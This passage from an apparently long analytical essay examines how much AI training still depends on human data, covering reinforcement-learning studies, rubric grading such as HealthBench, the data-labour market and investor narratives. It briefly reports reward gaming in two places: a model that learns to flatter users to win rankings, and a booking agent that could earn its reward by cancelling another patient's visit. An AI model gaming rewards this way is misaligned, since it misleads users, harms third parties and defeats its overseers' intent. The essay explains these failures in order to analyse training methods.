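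AlphaProof is good evidence that the imitation ceiling exists and that a system can pass it. Hubert and colleagues tracked its success on problems kept out of training, and it rose steadily from the level of the network that had only imitated human steps. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. (The contestants had nine hours over two days. AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variations of each problem it solved, after experts had translated the questions into Lean by hand.)

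AlphaProof gives much weaker support to the idea of removing people from training. Human demonstrations were a tiny share of what it learned from, but it depended on a million problems, a library of definitions and a large amount of text, all written by people. As with R1-Zero, training relied on problems for much of what demonstrations used to provide.

### Can a little feedback steer a lot of learning?

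Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but most of what people want from AI has no such definite check. Many things can be measured, such as exam results, energy use and heart rates, but someone has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton propose a two-level scheme. At the lower level, an agent learns to maximise a reward built from measurements. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts how the reward combines them.

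They suggest using a neural network to combine the measurements, but a weighted sum is enough to show the idea. If $m_i$ are the measurements and $w_i$ their weights, the system looks for

$$\max_w F(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi E\Big[\sum_i w_i m_i\Big]$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the behaviour that earns the most reward under the weights $w$, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with that behaviour.

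In the essay's example, a user asks an assistant to "improve my fitness", and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The numbers below are invented. Each plan has a score for how much it improves each measurement, and a negative score means the measurement got worse.

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps | Reward with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
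| A long run before dawn | 4 | −5 | 9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Shorter runs and earlier nights | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The system first gives steps the most weight, so the assistant recommends running before dawn. After two weeks the user complains of exhaustion. The system shifts weight from steps to heart rate and sleep, and the assistant switches to the second plan. One complaint has changed what the assistant learns from thousands of later readings. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of autonomous learning.

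This could raise the judging ceiling considerably. The user might have rejected running less if asked to rate it in advance, but can feel the benefit afterwards. The ceiling remains because human satisfaction is still the final goal, a description the essay accepts in another footnote. If a plan felt wonderful for years while slowly damaging the user's heart, the feedback would reward it. The assistant also cannot take account of low iron unless somebody decides to include a blood test among the measurements.

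Learning from experience has limits too, because some mistakes do serious damage. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion in which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an AI learn to control the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider by trial and error. A single mistake could send protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Another physicist, Kyle Cranmer, said that reinforcement learning suits situations where people can run many experiments quickly and almost for free. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that it belongs where mistakes are small. A health assistant cannot learn about anaemia by failing millions of times, as AlphaProof can with proofs, because its mistakes could harm people.

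### Does reinforcement learning add anything to pretraining?

AlphaProof was a specialised system. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches general language models new ways of reasoning or only brings out those they learned in pretraining. If it only brings out existing ones, human text might limit these models more than Silver and Sutton's examples suggest.

Much of the dispute turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a given problem each time, then for that problem

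$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60% on one such problem but lowers it to zero on another, the average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 2% to 30%, which makes the model far more useful. With 128 attempts per problem, the average falls from 92% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

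*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several models before and after training with verifiable rewards, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

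Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the researchers read some of the reasoning. For 24 of 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, at least one attempt used valid reasoning. On very hard competition problems, some of the base model's correct answers also included reflection, in which the model goes back over its own work. Many people had taken reflection as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught models something new.

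Later work found other signs of reasoning ability in base models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first one or two tokens of a response can be enough to make a base model reason. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model could already solve all 29 before reinforcement learning when given 64 attempts at each, and its average success rate per attempt was 23.5%. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing abilities, while longer training can add modest new ones.

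A user who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one correct attempt out of 128, so training a model to give that answer reliably is a real improvement, even if it isn't a new ability. Yue and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current methods and call for better ones. They found that distillation did extend what a model could solve, because a stronger teacher supplied reasoning that the student lacked. This fits poorly with the removal narrative, since models in their experiments learned to solve new problems through imitation but not through trial and error.

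### Random rewards that raise scores

Even more strangely, some models improve when trained with rewards that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect reward checks, summarises the dispute over this finding. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 21.4 points on a test called MATH-500, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding incorrect labels, or merely the right format, has also produced strong results. Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo2, improved much less.

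Memorisation is one likely explanation. The Qwen model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Evidently the test problems, or close copies, were in Qwen's training data, and almost any further training might make the model more likely to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked this with newly generated arithmetic problems. On these, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards and little or erratically with random ones, and its performance collapsed when the rewards were reversed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same memorisation effect in a newer Qwen model, but not in Llama or OLMo models.

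Another explanation is clipping, a limit on how much one training update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. Random rewards might then strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, and Qwen tended to reason in a style like computer code, which suits mathematics. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to changes in how varied the model's outputs are, and warns that a different prompt format can substantially change the scores of Qwen's mathematics models before training.

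The dispute is still open, but it matters for judging claims about learning from experience, because a model's higher score on an old test may show only that the test was in its training data. Rewards can still teach a model something. On the fresh arithmetic problems, correct rewards took the Qwen model past its previous best result from 16 attempts, though a Llama model did not get that far.

### Experiments that control the pretraining

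Nobody outside the lab that trained a commercial model knows exactly what was in its pretraining data, so it is hard to show that an ability is new. Several research groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on data they chose themselves.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models on computer-generated word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved the models' first attempts but not their pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much harder than that.

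Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a skill learned in one setting, such as counting animals in a zoo, would carry over to another, such as teachers in a school. It did if simple examples from the second setting made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but not if they made up 0.1% or less. They think these results explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that found no new abilities had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers heavily, while studies that found new abilities had used unfamiliar tasks of suitable difficulty.

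*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a puzzle in which every step can be checked. The model has to shrink a string of letters to a single letter using fixed rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". Pretraining included only single steps like these. The researchers then gave the model problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for the space allowed, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter.

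The base model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems, and none of the 32 hardest, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve even hard ones within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a". It first got better at single steps, and shortcuts overtook them only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy to imitate its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also learned the invalid steps in some successful attempts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are common in them. They found a similar advantage for GRPO when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

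A computer program generated the pretraining data in both of these experiments, so they are about pretraining in general rather than human data in particular. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of up to a billion parameters on games that people had played on the website Lichess, then trained them on chess puzzles with verifiable rewards. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of good moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also raised the probability of some wrong moves.

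They found that a model's score on the puzzles, $R$, grew with the computing power $C$ spent on reinforcement learning roughly as

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount $C_{\text{ref}}$. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds $B$ points, and $B$ was larger for models that had studied more human games. The more the models had learned from people, in other words, the more they gained from each further stretch of practice. The best division of effort also changed with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share of computing power worth spending on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew.

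Chess is a revealing choice because AlphaZero had already mastered it without any human games. Shen and colleagues discuss that precedent, but they consider learning only from experience not yet practical for language models. As in *StarCraft II*, a learner that started at random would almost never earn a reward. Human data may well be unnecessary in principle but still be the only practical way to begin.

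### Proofs that nobody had written

Even if reinforcement learning only brought out what a base model could already do, human knowledge wouldn't necessarily be a ceiling. A base model might have a small chance of producing an argument that no person has ever made, and training could make that chance large. Results in mathematics in 2026 provided an answer to whether a system that began with human text can produce something new and correct.

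In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof was completely new. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version of the proof.

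These cases were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis that djbinder published on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI systems did more than search for counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of their results than of recent human ones.

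The models began with mostly human text, which could not have contained proofs that nobody had written, so the results refute the starting-point ceiling, at least for mathematics. Many of the ideas behind the proofs, perhaps all, were no doubt already in the literature. But human mathematicians also work from known definitions and techniques, and if recombining them doesn't count as going beyond existing knowledge, hardly any human discovery does.

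The proofs also fit Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation alone is not enough. A proof is either valid or not, so developers can reward successful attempts in training, and a system can discard failed ones while it searches. But the results are only indirect evidence for that claim. A direct test would give the same problems to an otherwise identical model that had learned only by imitation.

People were still involved. Mathematicians had posed the problems and, over decades, worked out which ones were worth solving. According to Radar Digital's account of a Google DeepMind proof in number theory (December 2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that found it. Writing about AlphaProof a year earlier, Hubert and colleagues called it an open question how to give an AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful.

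### What does Sutton think now?

Sutton has often been harsher about language models in public remarks than in the 2025 essay. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reported that he predicted that June that people would come to see them as a "momentary fixation of the world". In September, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) presented him as believing that language models are a dead end. The host sympathetically summarized his view as being that they cannot learn on the job, and that making them bigger won't change this.

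Sutton had already allowed for results like the proofs of 2026. In remarks reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (2026), he described discovery as generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He said ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step, but he called several systems that have it "capable of true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both are built on pretrained language models. His 2026 criticism was therefore of generation without testing, and it doesn't apply to a model that works with a proof checker.

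Sutton's other complaint, that models stop learning once training ends, is separate from whether human data is a ceiling. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), the page for a podcast interview, describes his "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In a group interview that Jin reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai (2026), he said he was somewhat disappointed by the past eight years because the industry had concentrated on human data. A finished proof doesn't answer the complaint about continual learning, because it shows what a system can find out during one project, and Sutton wants systems that keep learning for a lifetime.

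In the same podcast he said the industry was making "a big mistake" by turning to synthetic data, which is training data written by models or produced in simulations. According to The Next Web, he argues that no simulation can capture the physical world and that there is "no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". He also objects that somebody has to choose which data to generate, which brings back the human judgment that *The Bitter Lesson* warned against.

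The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. One group of researchers found that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, but another found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, not when developers add it to their existing data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. The Next Web points out that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. For example, AlphaProof, which Sutton praises, trained on 80 million synthetic problems. A model wrote them, and researchers decided what kind to ask for.

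His objection is much stronger for the blood test. A model can invent a thousand patients and guess how each would react to an explanation of low ferritin, but it bases those guesses on what it has already learned about people, so they cannot reveal where that knowledge is wrong. Real patients can reveal those errors by saying they were frightened or had misunderstood. Sutton would call their reactions experience, and they are also human input.

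## Who does the human work now, and how much of it is there?

AI developers paid suppliers of human training data far more in 2026 than in 2024. Measured in dollars, human input has risen, which contradicts the removal narrative's descriptive claim. The change in hours worked is harder to judge, because much of the new money goes to people whose time costs many times more.

### What do developers pay for human data?

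The most detailed figures concern Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade training data. According to financial documents seen by The Information, Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

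Gross revenue is everything the customers pay, and most of it goes to the workers. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) summarised the same documents in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* and put the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million in six months. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025, so contractors could have earned at most about $264 million in all of 2025.

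One company's growth may only be another's loss. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then a leading supplier, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers who reportedly left Scale afterwards explain part of Mercor's rise. But the older suppliers were not big enough for this to explain all of the growth. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale $870 million. By the summer of 2026 Mercor was claiming annual recurring revenue of $2 billion, as Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported. Handshake, a graduate jobs site that moved into AI training, had reached nearly $1 billion a year, according to The Information. These two newer companies together were taking about $3 billion a year, more than Surge and Scale had taken in 2024. (Annualised figures flatter a growing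 company, because they multiply a recent month by twelve. Doubling Mercor's actual half-year revenue gives $1.2 billion, and on that basis the newer pair only slightly exceeds the older one. The total has still grown unless Surge and Scale have lost nearly all their business.)

Laboratories rarely publish what they spend on human data. A recruiters' guide, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, puts it at roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory, but the figure comes from micro1, a supplier that benefits if the market looks large. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated training environments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate,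 if micro1's figure is right for Anthropic, the company spends about 6% as much on human data as on computing and infrastructure. That percentage may well have fallen even as the amount has risen, but nobody outside the laboratories has the figures to check.

The number of workers is also uncertain. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. It has also said that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the journalist Josh Dzieza. If 30,000 people shared $410 million over 26 weeks, each earned about $525 a week. At $45 an hour, a rate in one of the job advertisements Dzieza describes, that is less than 12 hours of work a week each, or the work of about 8,700 full-time staff in total. Mercor's average rate may be quite different, and a higher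 one would mean fewer hours.

Differences in pay also make it risky to infer hours worked from spending. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys that rate, whereas a supplier to OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour in 2021. One hour of a lawyer's pay would have covered more than 200 hours of work in Kenya, so developers could have tripled their spending on people while buying less human time. The largest gap in the evidence on the descriptive claim is probably whether they have done so.

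### From comparing answers to writing tests

InstructGPT's contractors wrote and ranked answers. Rankings turned out to be a crude signal, because a model can score well through tricks. *Feeding the machine*, a report on the data industry, gives the example of a model that learns to tell users they have made an excellent point, which is easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources. Hiring experts to judge answers often only made the answers sound more expert.

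AI models improved faster at programming because a computer can run the code and test whether it works. According to Dzieza, AI companies responded by trying to create similar tests for work that had none, such as financial analysis and advertising copy. They have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes a piece of work good.

One of those professionals was a writer whom Dzieza calls Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of criteria explaining what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and then other workers reviewed it. A single task therefore supplied a problem, a demonstration and a set of criteria, which are three of the five kinds of human input. A diagram of the training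 method might nevertheless show only an automatic grader.

General annotators have lost work. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off at least 500 of them, about a third of its annotation team, while promising to increase its specialist tutors tenfold. The technology site AI Productivity reports that Mercor closed a project that employed roughly 5,000 people and offered a new one at lower hourly pay.

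Specialists also help to build *training environments*, working copies of software in which a model can practise. To train an agent to manage a clinic's bookings, for example, engineers build a copy of the booking system, and someone who has worked in a clinic fills it with believable patients, including one with a ferritin level of 9 who can't come on Tuesdays. The agent has to book her a repeat test within eight weeks. A program then checks that she has an appointment on a suitable day and that everyone else's appointments are still there. If the designers forget the second check, the agent can earn the reward by cancelling another patient's visit.

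Building test environments for agents is slow work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated software company in which agents browse, write code and message artificial colleagues. The researchers estimate that building it and its 175 tasks took about 3,000 hours of human work, or 17 hours per task. Once it was built, any number of agents could attempt the tasks without further human grading.

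The people who write such tasks are increasingly senior. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe OpenAI's GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move towards specifying and checking work as models do more of it, but find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far. The data industry seems to be an exception. It may also have trouble finding enough suitable people, a problem that Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* raises about the experts who train the company's models.

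### HealthBench: 262 physicians and a model that grades

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, is one of the best-documented examples of this kind of work. Arora and colleagues (*HealthBench*, 2025) worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. Language models generated many of the conversations, and people wrote others to expose weaknesses.

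The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A criterion with negative points describes something the answer should not do. To grade an answer, a model (GPT-4.1 in the original study) reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It repeats this for every criterion. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, the score is

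$$s = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

Here is an invented rubric for the ferritin question, with two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that iron stores are low | 8 | Met | Met |
| Names at least two common causes | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Advises seeing a doctor to find the cause | 7 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the patient there is nothing to worry about | −6 | Not met | Met |

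The positive points add up to 20. Answer A earns 15, so it scores 0.75. Answer B earns 13 but loses 6 for false reassurance, so it scores 0.35. The model made eight small decisions, but a physician had already decided that sending the patient to a doctor matters more than listing causes.

A model grader is useful only if it applies the criteria roughly as a physician would. To check this, Arora and colleagues asked physicians to judge some answers against 34 criteria that applied to many conversations. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the grader, but it also means that two doctors could judge the same answer differently.

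The researchers also asked physicians to write answers. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but on average they did not improve on answers from the April 2025 models. The grading probably favours models somewhat, because a long answer has more chances to meet a long list of criteria, and busy doctors write briefly. Even so, the result suggests why developers might stop buying demonstrations from physicians and keep buying criteria.

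HealthBench is a test, but a developer can use the same kind of score as a reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Scale AI, did this for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote their rubrics, so developers can partly automate writing the criteria too. The method worked better when that model was given a reference answer, which supplied some of the missing expertise.

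### How can human input fall and rise at once?

Grading one answer to every HealthBench conversation takes at least 48,562 decisions. A physician who spent a minute on each would need about 800 hours, and would have to repeat the work for each new model. Physicians wrote the grading criteria once, and GPT-4.1 can apply them as often as anyone will pay for the computing.

Suppose people prepare $n$ items of training data and spend $t$ hours on each, and a developer uses each item to grade $k$ answers. The total human time is $nt$, and the human time per answer is $t/k$. Raising $k$ lowers the time per answer but does not directly change the total. The next table compares two invented projects, one using RLHF and one using rubrics.

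| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Items people prepare | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Human time for each item | 5 minutes | 4 hours |
| Total human time | 4,167 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Answers scored in training | 250,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Human time per answer | 60 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Labour cost | $83,000 at $20 an hour | $800,000 at $100 an hour |

In the second project, the model writes 16 answers to each of 2,000 problems and returns to every problem 50 times. Human time per answer falls by 70%, so the method could truthfully be described as needing much less human input. But the total hours people work almost double, and the cost of their work rises nearly tenfold.

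This result depends on the developer wanting more graded answers than before. With only 250,000 answers to grade, reusing about 313 rubrics would be enough and would cut human work from 4,167 hours to 1,250. In practice, developers seem to have greatly increased the amount of training and extended it to law, medicine and office work, each of which needs its own rubrics. They also can't raise $k$ forever, because rubrics, like reward models, become less reliable when a model trains against them for too long.

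### Research on hidden labour

Social scientists were studying the people behind automatic systems well before ChatGPT. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri examined four platforms that divide jobs into small online tasks, and interviewed workers in India and the United States. In one of their examples, an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard fails an automatic identity check. The system sends his photographs to a worker in Hyderabad, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. Gray and Suri describe a "paradox of automation's last mile", in which every advance in automation removes some human tasks and creates new ones at the edge of what machines can do. Rubric writing fits this pattern, since few people needed rubrics for office work until models could attempt it.

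Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi proposed the word *heteromation* in 2014 for systems that pass essential tasks back to people, often for little or no pay, while someone else collects most of the benefit. A chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-down button and explains what went wrong does a small amount of this work. Mercor's accounts don't include it, so it is missing from the market figures.

These researchers argue that the way companies describe a system affects how they treat the people inside it. Lilly Irani made this point about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, in *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2015). Customers could send work to people through a programming interface, just as they would to software. This helped start-ups present themselves to investors as technology companies rather than employers of cheap labour. A customer who believes a machine did the work has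 no reason to ask what anyone earned. Hara and colleagues (2018) recorded the activity of 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers and found that they earned a median of about $2 an hour.

Reporters have found similar conditions in the work behind language models. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had hired workers in Kenya through an outsourcing company, Sama, to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and used the labels to train a filter for such material. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. The same year, Dzieza described a Kenyan annotator who spent eight hours labelling a few seconds of video for a self-driving car and earned about $10. *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who did tasks for a Scale subsidiary, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled their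 pay.

The main reply is that automation can spare people this kind of work. A filter can screen millions of passages after a few dozen people have labelled the first examples, and *Constitutional AI* replaced many human judgments of harmful answers with a model's. It would be strange to say that losing such tasks harms the workers' wellbeing, but it can reduce their income. When Sama ended its contracts with OpenAI early, most of the workers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. A developer could address both concerns by automating the review of the worst material and paying people properly for the work that remains.

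The specialist market gives some evidence on whether invisibility causes low pay. Katya's managers called her employer's customer only "the client", and she was never told whose model she was training or why. Most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Yet many of them earned far more than annotators in Kenya or the Philippines. Scarce skills, local wages and competition for the work probably explain more of the difference in pay than the practice of calling AI "autonomous" does.

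Invisibility may matter more for workers' security. Katya was relying on the money from her first project to rent a flat, but the project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Workers can't easily complain to a client they can't identify, nor can journalists or customers easily complain on behalf of workers they don't know exist.

### Is demand for people falling?

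The Australian company Appen, which built its business on large numbers of general annotators, reported that revenue fell from $388 million in 2022 to $273 million in 2023, and then it lost its contract with Google. As with Scale, customers may have needed less human work, or they may have bought it elsewhere.

Mercor expects its revenue to grow while the share that goes to workers shrinks. According to 茄子, the company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% by 2030, which would reduce the workers' share of revenue from about two-thirds to less than half. Mercor also expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. At a 46% margin, that would leave up to $1.5 billion a year for contractors, compared with about $820 million a year at the rate of early 2026. These are predictions for investors, so they may well be too optimistic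 about both growth and margins.

Mercor's chief executive made a stronger case for growth when announcing $750 million of new funding in November. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. The same month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company was seeking customers among Chinese developers.

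Dzieza is gloomier about what growth means for the workers. In an extract on Longreads, he writes that the number of people doing data work may keep rising, but any one job will last only until models can imitate it. People take years to become experts, and could eventually run out of skills to sell. On this view, the removal narrative describes fairly well what happens to a single task, but not what happens to the total amount of human work, because developers keep starting new tasks. How long that continues depends on whether models learn to set and check their own work in areas such as medicine, which nobody can predict from Mercor's revenue.

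Suppliers of human data have begun to tell the story themselves. Scale AI, which became known for selling human labels, published a response to Silver and Sutton's essay on the "era of experience". Scale accepts their argument, but describes the move to learning from experience as "a paradigm shift in the form factor of human data" and calls itself "uniquely positioned" to build the interactive environments that agents will need.

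This is a sales pitch, but the argument is reasonable. Real-world rewards are often rare, delayed or hard to interpret, and in professional work even a rare reward may be inaccurate. An agent that advises a patient about low iron might wait months to learn whether the advice helped, and might never learn whether something else caused the improvement. Someone has to build a setting where the agent can get useful feedback sooner, and Scale wants to sell that setting to the developers who used to buy its labels.

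## Has the story changed what is researched and funded?

Scale AI fitted its sales pitch to Silver and Sutton's essay, and David Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on the essay's ideas. The London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build a system that learns without human data. This was Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major investment) and valued the company at $5.1 billion. Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, describes its aim in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) as "a superlearner that discovers all knowledge from its own experience".

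Ineffable was only a few months old, so its investors were paying for an idea and the people who would pursue it. If the removal narrative has influenced funding anywhere, it should be here, and several of the investors published their reasons.

### What Ineffable's investors wrote

The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, sum up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent would begin with elementary motor skills and eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics. This goes further than the 2025 essay, in which Silver and Sutton credited training on human text with giving AI systems their breadth.

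Silver's reasons are similar to the essay's. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "go beyond what humans know", which he thinks requires a method that lets AI systems find things out for themselves. Kahn adds that purists like Silver believe an AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from scratch.

Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) tells the removal story outright. It calls the company the next logical step in research that has "progressively stripped human priors from AI", and lists the steps: Atari from pixels, Go without human games, chess and shogi from the rules, MuZero without the rules, then AlphaProof. The venture firm EQT gives a shorter version in *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, where Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues write, "Reduce the human scaffold."

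Some of Lightspeed's examples don't fit its story. AlphaGo, whose 37th move gave the post its title, had learned from human games, and AlphaProof, the last step on the list, used more human data than MuZero. Both are good examples of systems going beyond what people taught them, but they first learned a great deal from people.

Huang and Lin make a more consequential mistake. They write that removing human pretraining and relying on self-play raised the Go program's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Those figures match AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, but most of the gain between them came while the developers were still using human games. Huang and Lin's account of the gain is the causal claim of the removal narrative, and Sequoia used it to explain an investment in the largest seed round in European history.

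Sequoia might have invested even if someone had corrected the figure. Investors write these posts after deciding, partly to flatter the founder, and they also give other reasons for investing. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* repeats the thesis that human knowledge is the ceiling on intelligence, but also calls the investment "the ultimate people bet". Huang and Lin describe Silver as one of very few people able to scale up reinforcement learning.

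Other famous researchers have raised at least a billion dollars with different plans. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) mentions AMI Labs, led by Yann LeCun, which raised $1.03 billion two months earlier to build models of how the world works. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by January, according to Kahn. So a start-up evidently doesn't need the removal narrative to raise that much, though a well-known founder seems to help. The narrative may have had more influence on how Silver chose to spend the money.

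### What will people still do at Ineffable?

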